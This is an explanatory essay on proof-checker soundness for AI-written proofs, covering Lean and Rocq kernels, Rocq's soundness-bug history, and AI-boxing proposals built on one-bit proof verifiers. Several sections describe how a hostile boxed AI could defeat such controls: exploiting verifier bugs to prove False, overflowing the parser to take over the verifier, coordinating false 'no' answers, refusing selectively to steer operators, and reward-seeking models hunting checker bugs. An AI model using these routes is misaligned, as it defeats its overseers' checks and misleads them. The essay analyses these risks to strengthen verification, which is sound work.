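# Soundness of the proof checker when an AI writes the proofs

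## What a proof checker does and what it asks us to trust

A proof assistant is software that people or AI systems use to write mathematical proofs in a formal language and check them. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are well-known examples. A formal proof spells out every inference down to the rules of logic, which a proof in a journal hardly ever does, so a program can check mechanically whether each step follows. A proof checker is any program that does this for a given proof and a given statement. The kernel is the component of a proof assistant that makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof.

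Barendregt and Wiedijk explain in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, but an algorithm can decide whether a given formal text is a proof of a given statement. Formal proof therefore appeals to people who worry about AI. A mathematician who receives a formal proof from an AI system can run the checker without having to trust the system or understand how it found the proof. But the mathematician still has to trust the checker, which is itself a program and can have bugs.

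### From source text to proof term

The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter describes how Lean processes a theorem written as text in a file. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, and macros rewrite shorthand in the tree into plainer syntax. The elaborator, a large and complicated program, then translates the result into Lean's core language, which is small, fully explicit and unpleasant to write by hand. As it does this, it works out the types and arguments that the author left implicit and rewrites recursive functions into a primitive form that always terminates.

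Tactics also run at this stage. A tactic is a command, such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction on n", that builds a piece of the proof in the core language. When all the tactics have run, they have produced a proof term, the complete low-level record of the proof. The elaborator passes this term and the statement, but not the tactics, to the kernel. The kernel does none of the elaborator's guesswork and only checks that the term obeys the rules of the core language.

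A tactic can be as convoluted as its author likes, because the kernel checks the term it produces. For that reason, according to the Lean Language Reference, bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole. The Rocq manual makes the same point about plugins from outside developers. A language model that writes Lean can be treated like any other untrusted tactic, since the kernel also checks the terms its proofs produce.

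### Checking "p implies (q implies p)"

Consider the statement that p implies (q implies p), for any propositions p and q. In Lean a user might prove it with two tactics: `intro hp hq`, which assumes p and q and names the two assumptions, and `exact hp`, which offers the first assumption as the answer. With p and q written out as arguments, the proof term is this:

`fun (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) => hp`

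Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a value of that type, so a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The term above is a function that takes two propositions p and q, a proof hp of p, and a proof hq of q, and returns hp. To check the proof, the checker computes the function's type and compares it with the statement. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, written for people who want to build their own checker, gives the rules, which apply to this term as follows.

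1. The kernel looks over the statement, `∀ p q : Prop, p → (q → p)`. The theorem's name must be new, and every variable must belong to a quantifier.
2. The statement must be a type. Since p and q are propositions, so is q → p, and so is p → (q → p). Quantifying over all propositions could push the result up into a larger class of types, but Lean has a special rule here: a "for all" that ends in a proposition is itself a proposition.
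3. Turning to the proof term, the kernel opens the function one argument at a time. For each argument it confirms that the declared type really is a type, puts a fresh symbol carrying that type in the argument's place, and moves inward. It does this for p, q, hp and hq.
4. What remains is the body, `hp`. Its symbol carries the type p, so the body has type p.
5. The kernel backs out, closing the arguments in reverse order. Closing hq gives the type q → p, closing hp gives p → (q → p), and closing the two propositions gives `∀ p q : Prop, p → (q → p)`.
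6. Finally it compares the type it has computed with the statement. They agree piece by piece, and Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the store of results that later proofs can use.

If we change the last word of the term from `hp` to `hq`, the computed type becomes p → (q → q). The statement has p in place of the final q, so the kernel rejects the term.

Logicians call this natural deduction, the system of rules that Gerhard Gentzen published in 1934 and that Barendregt and Wiedijk reproduce. One rule lets us derive anything we have already assumed, which here gives p from the assumptions p and q. Another turns a derivation of B from the assumption A into a derivation of "A implies B", and the proof uses it twice. Longer proofs also apply functions to arguments, which is how they use earlier theorems. The kernel then checks that each argument has the type the function requires.

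The example makes the kernel's work look easier than it is. Most of the difficulty is in comparing types, because two types can look different and still count as equal when one computes to the other, as 2 + 2 computes to 4. The kernel therefore has to unfold definitions and run functions. To do this fast enough, the existing Lean kernels cache results, unfold definitions lazily and hand arithmetic on large numbers to native routines. They must also check every inductive type, a data type that a user defines by listing the ways to construct its values, and generate the rules for reasoning about it. Barendregt and Wiedijk conceded that computation puts "somewhat of a strain" on the ideal of a simple checker, but defended it by arguing that the basic steps of computation are simple. Those steps are simple, but the caches and shortcuts are less obviously so.

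### Recorded proofs and protected theorems

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system dates from 1968, stressed that a proof can run to megabytes while the program that checks it stays short, because logic has few rules. A mathematician or logician can then read the program. Barendregt and Wiedijk turned this into a requirement called the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof assistant meets if it offers "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". In practice, the system must record its proofs in full, and anyone who doubts a proof must be able to run a different checker on the record.

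The Rocq manual uses the phrase more loosely, to mean keeping a small trusted part inside a larger proof assistant, which doesn't require a second program. The stricter definition is more useful to someone who distrusts the whole installation, because they can write the second program themselves. Lean meets the stricter definition. An exporter writes the declarations to a file, and independent versions of the kernel exist in Rust and in Lean itself. *Type Checking in Lean 4* estimates that writing another would take more than an afternoon but is within reach of a determined amateur.

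Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes the main alternative, the LCF architecture, which arose from a shortage of memory. Robin Milner's 1972 proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored whole proofs on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte, and the proofs filled it. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep only the theorems. Theorems are values of a special type that the programming language protects, so other code can create them only by calling a fixed set of functions, which correspond to the axioms and inference rules of the logic. However a program combines these calls, any theorem it produces must have come from the axioms by the rules. Isabelle and HOL Light both use this architecture.

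In a system of this kind, the proof above takes three calls. The first returns the theorem "p, assuming p". The second returns "q implies p, assuming p". The third discharges the assumption and returns "p implies (q implies p)". To save memory, the system then keeps this theorem but no record of how it was derived.

A sceptic then has to trust the kernel that ran, since it leaves no certificate behind. Paulson, who helped to create Isabelle, has little patience with the "moral superiority" he hears from people who store their proofs, and the two approaches differ less than that phrase suggests. *What the Proofs Assume*, a page about the proofs for the operating-system kernel seL4, mentions that Isabelle/HOL also supports checking by a separate small tool. For AI-written proofs, though, a recorded proof has a practical advantage. In an LCF system the prover's code runs inside the same program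 as the protected type, so the system relies on the programming language to prevent forgery. A recorded proof is only data, so the recipient can check it on a machine that has never run the prover's code.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for acceptance to mean that a proof exists. It is larger than the kernel. For Lean, going largely by the lists in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, it has roughly these layers:

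- the logic, including any built-in rules for numbers and text
- the kernel's code, which has to apply the rules of that logic and no others
- the language runtime and libraries underneath, for instance the routines for large-number arithmetic
- the compiler that turned the kernel's source code (C++, for the official one) into machine instructions
- the operating system and the hardware, down to the stray cosmic ray
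- the display of the statement, meaning the software that shows a person what the checker has accepted

It is easy to forget that we also trust how statements and definitions are displayed. A malicious author could redefine some notion deep in the dependencies, where no referee will look, or use lookalike Unicode characters so that an altered definition prints like the familiar one. The checker would then correctly accept a proof of something other than what the reader thinks it proved.

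Running several independent checkers helps with some of these layers. The guide explains that a false proof gets past all of them only through a fault they share. They all share the same logic, so adding more checkers doesn't protect against a fault in it. Everyday use of Lean also adds to what must be trusted. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), which describes a collaboration that settled some 22 million algebraic implications with Lean, points out that users have some freedom to add declarations to the environment unchecked. The collaboration replayed everything through the kernel to close that gap.

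Whether we can trust a proof assistant depends on whether its logic is consistent (free of contradictions), whether its kernel implements that logic, and whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. The seL4 project lists the first two as separate assumptions, and remarks that if the logic were inconsistent, mathematics in general would have a much bigger problem than one operating-system kernel. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so within the logic we can only hope to prove a conditional statement about a proof assistant's kernel. Wiedijk's *Proof Checking the Proof Checker* states it this way: if the logic is consistent, the program will never accept a proof of a contradiction.

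No checker can determine whether a statement expresses what its author meant, because a proof can be correct even when the statement it proves is badly worded. Bolan and colleagues conclude that only human review can catch such mistakes.

Finally, we have to trust that the kernel's software is implemented correctly, and this is the question that AI-written proofs make pressing. A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a checker accept something that is not a proof. Bolan and colleagues call such bugs rare but not unknown, and Rocq has had about one a year. Some researchers have even built checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness.

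Kernel size is a crude guide to the risk, which is why people in this field count lines. Wiedijk quotes about two bugs per thousand lines for production software and 0.1 for programs on NASA's space missions, and gives the kernel sizes of the time (some years after 2000) as 14,000 lines for Coq and 700 for HOL Light. At the production rate, Coq's kernel would have about 28 bugs and HOL Light's one or two. At NASA's rate, Coq's would have one or two and HOL Light's probably none. These figures overstate the danger, because many kernel bugs only cause a crash or make the kernel reject a valid proof.

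### One proof of False is enough

False is a proposition that should have no proof, and under the usual rules of logic anything follows from it. Lean gets this rule by defining False as an inductive type with no constructors. To define a function on an inductive type, one supplies a case for each constructor. False has no constructors, so one can define a function from proofs of False to proofs of any proposition without supplying any cases. Given a proof of False, that function returns a proof that 2 = 5, of any open conjecture, or of the conjecture's negation.

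If a bug lets the kernel accept a proof of any refutable statement, it also lets the kernel accept a proof of False. For example, "not 0 = 1" is short for "0 = 1 implies False", so applying the ordinary proof of "not 0 = 1" to a bogus proof of 0 = 1 gives a proof of False. A soundness bug in the treatment of some exotic inductive type therefore matters even to a number theorist who would never use such a type, because a prover searching for any term the kernel accepts can exploit the bug in a proof about numbers. Existing theorems do not become false, and proofs that don't rely on the flaw are as good as before, but we can no longer identify those proofs by acceptance alone.

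False can also be introduced openly through an axiom, a statement that the system accepts without proof and that later proofs may use. The kernel checks only that an axiom is well formed. In an example from the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* chapter, one line declares an axiom whose statement is False, and the next derives 2 = 5 from it. Bolan and colleagues rightly distinguish this from a soundness bug, because the kernel has correctly verified that 2 = 5 follows from what the user assumed. A bad axiom can also look plausible. The same chapter uses classical logic to derive a contradiction from a principle about functions on lists that programmers use for reasoning in some languages.

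Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, another makes related elements equal in a quotient, and the third allows the choice of an element from any non-empty type. The placeholder `sorry` lets an unfinished proof compile by assuming the missing step. It uses another axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. Further axioms record that a proof relied on running compiled code, and accepting them means trusting the entire Lean compiler. Whoever receives a proof has to decide which axioms to allow, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems.

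### A checker of 2,668 lines

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) investigates how small the trusted base can be when the checker still has to do something useful. Its checker is for proof-carrying code, where an untrusted source sends a program with a proof that it is safe to run. Safe means that the program, running on a Sparc processor, will never execute an illegal instruction or access memory outside a given range. The checker has 2,668 lines, of which 803 are C and 1,865 are axioms and definitions that the C program reads when it starts.

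| Part of the checker | Lines |
|---|---|
| Axioms and definitions: logic | 135 |
| Axioms and definitions: arithmetic | 160 |
| Axioms and definitions: encoding of Sparc instructions | 460 |
| Axioms and definitions: effects of Sparc instructions | 1,005 |
| Axioms and definitions: what "safe" means | 105 |
| C code: parser | 428 |
| C code: type checking and comparison of terms | 167 |
| C code: storage of proofs as graphs | 111 |
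| C code: main program, input and output, error messages | 97 |

In Appel and colleagues' proof checker, the code that decides whether a proof is valid takes up 167 lines. The description of the Sparc processor is nearly nine times as long and must be trusted just as much, because a mistake there changes what the safety theorem means. They could also run their proofs through an older system, Twelf, but a second checker would have added only limited assurance because they had no independent version of the axioms and definitions, which made up two thirds of the trusted base.

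To stay this small, the checker does not fill in omitted details automatically, which would have added about 5,000 lines of trusted code. Proofs therefore have to arrive fully explicit, as enormous graphs. One test proof had 4.2 million nodes, and the checker processed it in about ten seconds. The program calls no library functions, on the grounds that libraries often have bugs, and it uses the operating system only to read its input and to quit. It does include 55 extra lines for arithmetic, because they remove the need for millions of lines of axioms. The C code compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a patient person to read and compare with the source. That comparison would reveal even a back door that the compiler had secretly planted in the checker.

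Randy Pollack, who worked on the reliability of proof checkers, wrote in 1996 that a bug in the computing platform was unlikely to make a checker accept a bad proof. Appel and colleagues replied that their situation was adversarial. The sender of a proof may have studied a copy of the checker and of the compiler that built it, and can look for a bug and then construct a proof around it. An AI system rewarded in training only when the checker accepts its proofs can end up searching for such bugs too, even with no attacker directing it.

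## A boxed prover that outputs one checked bit

Some writers on AI safety have considered a prover that is itself the attacker. They asked whether anyone could confine an AI far more intelligent than its makers, and possibly hostile to them, and still get something useful from it. One answer was to let it output only proofs, which a machine would check. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes this idea to its limit. In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard list of axioms for mathematics.

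### How Alice shrinks the box

Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the piece as a dialogue. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that it is only as safe as its goals, and that its designers may get those goals wrong. Alice then adds one restriction after another, mostly in response to Bob's objections.

| Alice's restriction | Danger it should remove |
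|---|---|
| A sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link | The AI acts on the world physically |
| Three layers of simulation, and no information about the hardware | The AI signals through radio waves from its own circuits |
| No information about humans | The AI manipulates the people who read its answers |
| Answers of only a few bits | The AI works out what humans are like from its own code, and manipulates them anyway |
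| Control over when the answer comes out | The AI sends a message through the length of the delay |
| Only proofs of theorems chosen in advance, which a verifier reads before it outputs 0 or 1 | The AI gives a false or slanted answer |
| Thermite, which destroys the verifier afterwards | Presumably, someone later reads the proof or uses the machine |

Just before she restricts the AI to theorems, Alice suggests asking it which of two policies is better. The answer takes only one bit, but Bob objects that she can't trust it. The AI might cooperate with future AIs it has never communicated with, and choose whichever answer makes a hostile future AI more likely. Theorems avoid this problem because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why.

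Bob then agrees that "this complete system might actually work", and the rest of the dialogue is about whether it would be useful. The verifier is mentioned in only one line, and neither speaker asks whether it is correct. But if it can accept something that isn't a proof, Alice again has only a one-bit answer from an AI she can't trust, which Bob had just rejected.

Bob complains that the system is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then open, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She replies that the box could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob grants that some fields would be decades ahead, but estimates that MIRI's own research would be a week or a month ahead, because most of that work is thinking up the theorems. If the AI also proposed theorems, it would have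 a rich output channel again and could slip a trick into the design of a future AI.

This objection is to the box as a way of averting catastrophe. The dialogue still makes it look fairly useful as a tool for mathematicians. The objection also depends on the operators learning nothing beyond the bit. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a copy of the dialogue with discussion attached, points out that they can recover a whole solution by asking whether one exists that starts with 1, or with 0, and so on. That works if the AI always tries its best, but an AI that sometimes declines to answer can cause trouble either way.

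### From one bit to a whole answer

Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2010) described a hostile genie in a bottle that can speak only through a filter in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* The filter checks whether the genie has supplied a valid proof and reports yes or no after exactly ten minutes. The genie is released into another world if the answer is yes and destroyed if it is no. Christiano didn't want anyone to read the proof itself, because a valid proof can still contain an encoded threat, and a genie with many valid proofs to choose from could pick the most harmful.

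The owner instead asks a series of fresh genies whether they can find a proof of length 1, of length 2, and so on. Once one succeeds, the owner asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0, then extends the prefix one bit at a time. If every genie does its best, the answers spell out the shortest proof they can find, or the first in dictionary order if there are several of that length, so no genie has chosen the proof.

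This takes about two questions per bit, but Christiano sketched a faster method. The owner finds the length by binary search, then adds random constraints, each of which about half of the candidate proofs satisfy. If N proofs have the right length, about N/2^k of them satisfy k constraints, so only one or two remain when k is close to log₂ N. A second binary search finds the right k. The last genie then outputs its whole proof, which is safe if only one proof has the right length and satisfies the constraints. For a proof a trillion bits long, each search takes about 40 questions, since 2^40 is roughly a trillion, so the total is about 80.

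Christiano later added a note that the scheme doesn't work; its weakness is the incentives. Yudkowsky had objected in the comments that genies in separate bottles could predict one another's choices and coordinate without contact. A genie can't fake a yes, because the filter requires a proof, but it can fake a no by withholding one. A pattern of false noes would steer the search towards a proof the genies prefer.

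*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a forum post from August 2022, deals with part of this problem. The post uses "pivotal act" to mean an act that prevents others from building a dangerous AI. It extends Yudkowsky's box to all problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions where every yes has a certificate that a computer can check efficiently. One example is whether a given number has a factor between 2 and 1,000, where the certificate is the factor. Another is whether a theorem has a proof below a given length. The AI gives its certificate to a checker, which outputs one bit and discards the certificate. If the checker doesn't report success, the true answer may be no, or the AI may have failed or refused to provide a valid certificate.

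The post then replaces the certificate with an interactive proof, in which a verifier with modest computing power asks a powerful, untrusted prover random questions. In a textbook example, the prover claims that two networks differ no matter how their nodes are relabeled. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it picked. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is about one in a million.

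*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* explains that, with methods of this kind, an efficient verifier can check any computation that needs a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, even one that takes exponentially long. This includes proofs that the answer is no, for instance that no certificate of length n starts with 0. False "no" answers, which undermined Christiano's scheme, would then fail the check. The AI could still refuse to answer, but the operators would know they had no answer.

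One reader objected in the comments that a 1 would only show that a design for, say, a nanotechnology system exists, and that finding it might still be extremely hard. The reply was that the operators can extract the design by binary search. Refusal is a harder problem, which the post's author considers potentially fatal to the scheme. An AI could choose which questions to answer so that people ask different ones and end up carrying out a plan that suits it. The author suggests switching between AIs or committing in advance to a sequence of questions, but isn't confident in either.

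Bob's complaint about theorems also applies to the post, since nobody has mathematically defined most of the questions that matter for AI safety. Many of them depend on outside facts or human judgement. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) explains that this makes verification difficult, because when a computation consults a database or a person many times, a verifier that consults them far less often may miss the one answer that matters.

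### What these proposals say about the checker

Proposals for a boxed prover mostly contain very little about the checker's soundness. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls its verifier "hopefully bug-free" and leaves a provably safe one to future work. Christiano's readers did argue about the filter. RolfAndreassen asked what filter could recognise a proof of the Riemann hypothesis yet resist manipulation by a genie much smarter than its owner. When jsteinhardt suggested an automated proof checker, DSimon replied that it would have to be entirely free of bugs and exploits, and jimrandomh answered that such checkers already existed.

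That was too confident, given Rocq's record of soundness bugs. jsteinhardt asked how anyone could know, and guessed that a checker would have about a 99.9 percent chance of containing no errors, assuming one error per million lines of code. After another reader posted evidence about real software, jsteinhardt revised the rate to one error per 10,000 lines for very good code. At that rate, a checker of the same length would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no errors. jsteinhardt also considered keeping the AI from learning about the checker, but saw no way to do this for an AI with free access to information about the world.

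The discussion under Christiano's preceding post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, is more detailed. In that post's design, the AI runs under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data that it cannot read. An arbiter, also under encryption, tests whether the AI's output meets a specification, and the operators decrypt only output that passes. *FHE can't save us*, a reply from 2024, estimates that this takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as running the program unencrypted and concludes that the method is impractical.

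Christiano assumed a tamper-proof arbiter. One commenter pointed out that the AI can send only one bit to humans but millions of bits to the arbiter, "which might be corruptible". The reply was to keep the arbiter simple enough that people can prove how it will behave. Another commenter asked whether anyone would trust the soundness of a proof system enough to act on a proof from a hostile superintelligence. Those who answered said only that computers can check proofs mechanically.

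Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, treat the reliability of mathematical software as a safety problem. They regard computer algebra systems as primitive "math oracles" and want to integrate them with theorem provers. They argue that a flaw in this software may be harmless when mathematicians use it, but that a larger AI system relying on the software could exploit the flaw to manipulate its user.

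### When the verifier is unsound

Suppose that the verifier has a soundness bug and the AI finds it. With a sound verifier, the AI can produce a 1 only if the theorem has a proof, and its one freedom is to withhold the proof. With the bug it can produce a 1 for any theorem, because a proof of False yields them all. The bit then tells the operators what the AI wants them to believe and nothing about the theorem. (How much confidence a 1 deserves when nobody knows whether the AI has found a bug is a separate calculation.)

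The harm from a false 1 depends on the question. For the Riemann hypothesis, it would mislead mathematicians, but for "this AI design meets our safety specification", it might lead the operators to switch the design on. The operators could protect themselves by never using the bit to settle a decision they wouldn't leave to the AI, but then they would have little reason to ask the question.

A bug in the checker does more harm when the prover answers many questions. In Christiano's extraction scheme, a sound filter at least restricts the genies to valid proofs. If a genie can get any text accepted by adding a passage that triggers the bug, the genies can make the answers spell out almost any message, including the threats that the scheme should keep out. Interactive proofs also require trusting the verifier's source of random numbers. In the example of the two networks, a prover that can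 predict which one the verifier will pick passes every round, whether or not the networks differ.

The verifier also has to read a file that the AI wrote, perhaps many megabytes long. Even in the small checker that Appel and colleagues built, the parser is more than twice as long as the code that decides whether a proof is valid. If the parser misreads the file, the verifier may correctly check something other than what the operators intended. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), where AI agents write the checkers and may be gaming their objective, a certified property therefore holds only for the input "as read by the trusted parser". As a precaution, the operators of a boxed prover should give the theorem to the verifier themselves, and the verifier should ignore any statement of it in the AI's file.

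A worse flaw is a parser that doesn't check whether its input fits into the memory allocated for it. In a language like C, the excess can overwrite other parts of the program and can even make the verifier execute instructions that the AI supplied. Checking every length before copying, or using a language that does so automatically, prevents this. Otherwise, the AI may take control of the verifier and no longer need to deceive it. It could then choose the bit, delay it, or use any other connection that the verifier's computer has. Alice would therefore have to confine the verifier as strictly as the AI, which she puts in a sealed chamber and a sandbox.

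The limit on output can hold even if the AI fully controls the verifier, provided that something else enforces it. If the verifier's own software enforces the limit, the AI can remove it. A commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposed "a stupid hardware switch" outside the box that removes everything except the first bit of the arbiter's message. With that switch and a separate clock that releases the bit at a fixed time, the AI still sends only one bit per question, and people still choose the questions. As the discussion brought out, though, a yes from a corrupted arbiter is poor evidence that the AI has found what the operators wanted, even with the switch.

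Burning the verifier with thermite still stops a corrupted verifier from affecting the next question, and if the proof burns with it, nobody can read the proof. But the de Bruijn criterion requires that a sceptic be able to check the proof with a second program, which is impossible once the proof is destroyed. Nobody can study the file later to find the bug, either. By contrast, a mathematician who keeps an AI's proof can recheck it years afterwards with a better checker.

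The operators of the box therefore have to do all their checking before the fire. They could give the same proof to several checkers and have a simple circuit output 1 only if all of them accept. One commenter considered two checkers that each have an exploitable hole with probability 0.5. If the holes are independent, the AI can fool both with probability 0.25, or perhaps less, because an input that exploits one checker may crash the other. Another commenter doubted that anyone could ever know that two checkers fail independently.

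## Rocq: about one soundness bug a year, then seven in three days

The developers of Rocq keep a public list of the critical bugs found in it since version 8.0 (2004), so we can count known bugs instead of guessing at errors per thousand lines. Debian's copy of the list, *critical-bugs.md*, shipped with version 8.20 in 2024, when the system was still called Coq. It contains 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones, and an old arithmetic bug that probably nobody could have exploited.

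An entry typically names the faulty component, the affected releases, the person who found the bug and the change that fixed it. Many entries also point to a file that demonstrates the bug, which the developers keep as a test. Another line records whether the bug affects coqchk, a separate program that rechecks compiled proofs. Entries usually note the risk too, which mostly means the chance that a user will run into the bug by accident.

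| Heading in the list | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Conversion machines (the programs that evaluate terms) | 19 |
| Universes | 7 |
| Typing of basic constructions | 6 |
| Conflicts with axioms in the library | 6 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Primitive projections (access to the fields of a record) | 3 |
| Side effects | 1 |
| Forgotten unsafe settings | 1 |
| Loading of compiled files | 1 |

Five of the fixed bugs involve termination checking, although it has no heading of its own. About fifteen involve universes, including those under other headings.

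*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes an average of one critical bug a year. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) reports that proofs of False are accepted "at least once a year" and attributes this to the implementation rather than the design. The list itself has 49 fixed bugs in twenty years, or about two and a half a year, but it counts bugs broadly. One never reached a release, and the developers describe another as "not a bug per se" because a library axiom turned out to be incompatible with the termination rules.

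### Why a function that never returns proves False

In Rocq, as in Lean, a proof is a program, and a proof by induction is a recursive function. To prove that every natural number has some property, we can write a function that takes a number n and returns a proof that n has the property. For n = 0 it returns a proof directly, and for larger n it calls itself on n − 1 and extends the proof it gets back. This works because the calls eventually reach 0.

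Now suppose the function calls itself on n instead. It never reaches 0, but it still type-checks, because the result of the call on n has exactly the type the function must return for n. Monniaux and Boulmé demonstrate the problem by switching off the termination check. They define a function that takes a number and whose return type can be any type. Its body just calls the function again with the same number. If we choose False as the type and 0 as the number, the result has the type of a proof of False. The kernel accepts it without running the function to the end, because it only checks the type.

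The termination checker is meant to reject such functions. It enforces the guard condition, which requires each recursive call to receive a smaller piece of the original argument, such as the tail of a list. No algorithm can recognise every function that terminates, so the checker has to reject some harmless ones. Users want it to accept more of these, but each extension of the rule gives the checker more to track.

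The entry "missing lift in checking guard" describes an error in how the termination checker handled variable numbers. The kernel identifies each variable by a number instead of a name. The number counts the enclosing functions between the variable's use and the place that introduced it. When the kernel moves an expression inside another function, it has to add one to the numbers of the outer variables, an adjustment called a lift. The checker omitted this lift in one place, so it could use information about the wrong variable when deciding whether an argument had become smaller.

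Bruno Barras, a Coq developer, found the bug and fixed it in December 2008. According to the entry, the bug dates from about version 5.10 and affects releases up to 8.1. The entry gives the risk as "unprobable by chance". The example that exposed the bug is now in the test suite, among the files that Rocq must reject.

### More than 256 constructors

The 19 bugs in the conversion machines arise because the kernel has to compute when it compares types. Its ordinary evaluator is slow, so Rocq has two faster ones. The virtual machine compiles terms into bytecode, which a C program runs. The native evaluator translates terms into OCaml and compiles that to machine code. Monniaux and Boulmé call both "complex machinery".

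A bug in the virtual machine affected inductive types with more than 256 constructors. An evaluator has to label constructors to tell them apart. The number 256 suggests that each label was one byte long, which can take only 256 values, so two constructors in a larger type would share a label. The virtual machine then treated them as the same value. But Rocq's logic proves that different constructors are never equal, so the two results together prove False.

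The bug dated from version 8.1. Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot found it, and Benjamin Grégoire fixed the virtual machine in March 2015 and backported the fix to several older versions. The entry's risk field is blank. Hardly anyone writes a type with that many constructors by hand, but a program that generates Rocq code easily could. Monniaux and Boulmé thought the bug was ludicrous and mentioned that it had appeared on a satirical website.

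The native evaluator had an equally simple naming bug. When translating to OCaml, it gave the Greek letter α and the plain text `__U03b1_` the same name, which was enough to equate True with False.

Fifteen of the 19 bugs affected only the fast evaluators. None of these affected coqchk, which doesn't contain those evaluators. That is a good reason to run coqchk on an untrusted proof, but it isn't fully independent, and several of the universe bugs appear in both programs.

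Three of the bugs, in versions 8.13 and 8.14, involved floating-point numbers or arrays and could corrupt memory. In the worst case, this lets a term take control of the program checking it. Mario Carneiro found that coqchk itself could run arbitrary code when it loaded a malicious file, because it didn't check the contents properly. In *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a thread on the Rocq forum, one reply explains that tactics can contain any bugs "as long as they do not corrupt memory". It adds that users can corrupt Rocq's memory, but doesn't suggest a fix.

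### Lost constraints between universes

A type of all types that contains itself leads to a paradox, much as the set of all sets that don't contain themselves does in naive set theory. Rocq avoids this with an infinite hierarchy of universes, each containing the ones below it. Users write `Type` for all of them, and the kernel works out the levels. While checking a proof, it collects constraints such as "this universe must lie below that one" and confirms that they can all hold at once. If it loses a constraint, a universe may contain itself, and Hurkens' paradox then gives a proof of False.

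Many of the universe bugs come from lost constraints, often in modules, which are packages of definitions. Comparing a module with its declared interface can create new constraints. Several versions of Rocq computed these constraints but didn't save them in the compiled file. Enrico Tassi discovered this by running coqchk on the Mathematical Components library, a large collection of formalised algebra, and the developers fixed it in March 2014. The bug's rating in the list is "could be exploited by mistake".

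Two of the six unfixed bugs concern `Print Assumptions`, Rocq's counterpart to Lean's `#print axioms`. The command should report when a theorem depends on universe checking having been switched off. VulnCheck's *coq and rocq prover print assumptions omits unsafe universe checking*, a security advisory from August 2026, explains how one of the bugs hides this dependence. When Rocq applies a functor, it can copy the body of a parameter into the result, and the copy loses the record that checking was off. `Print Assumptions` then reports no unusual assumptions, although coqchk still rejects the file. The bug has been in every version since 8.6, so anyone who accepts Rocq proofs from an untrusted prover should also run coqchk.

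The risk notes are less useful for this purpose. They are reasonable for a user who wants to avoid mistakes, and Monniaux and Boulmé use them this way when they ask whether a Rocq bug could have affected CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. But the fact that a bug is "unlikely to be activated by chance" does not protect against a prover that searches for anything the kernel accepts. One of the unfixed memory bugs is described in its note as unlikely to do more than crash Rocq "outside a deliberate attack".

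### Stérin's experiment

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, to run a team of agents looking for soundness bugs. He gave them hints from experts and lists of past bugs. With about 72 hours of compute, the agents found seven soundness bugs in Rocq, compared with a historical rate of about one a year.

The historical rate measures how fast people found bugs, not how many were in the code at any one time, so the comparison doesn't show that Rocq suddenly became much worse. Some of the bugs in the list lasted for a single minor release, while one in the treatment of universes, introduced in May 2006, survived until August 2019. If people find one bug a year, and a bug has been in the code for five years on average when they find it, then about five undiscovered bugs are present at any moment. At two and a half a year, the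 number is about twelve. These estimates include only bugs that people would eventually have found anyway. It is therefore not surprising that Rocq contained seven, and the rate rose because someone could find them more quickly.

Stérin also tested Lean and two independent checkers for it, nanoda (written in Rust) and lean4lean (written in Lean). The results can't rank the four programs by soundness, because the hints for Rocq were more precise. An expert who says which part of a kernel looks fragile has already done some of the search for bugs. The experiment also doesn't show how well a model would do without such hints.

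The model also sometimes reported that a bug could not be exploited, and experts then exploited it. A model's report that a flaw is harmless is therefore weak evidence, and a count of the bugs it classifies as serious may be too low. People also find it hard to judge whether a bug can be exploited. Gaëtan Gilbert found the problem underlying the universe bug that survived until 2019, Pédrot found a way to exploit it in versions 8.5 to 8.9, Matthieu Sozeau found variants, and Hugo Herbelin and Jason Gross needed further tricks to exploit it in 8.4.

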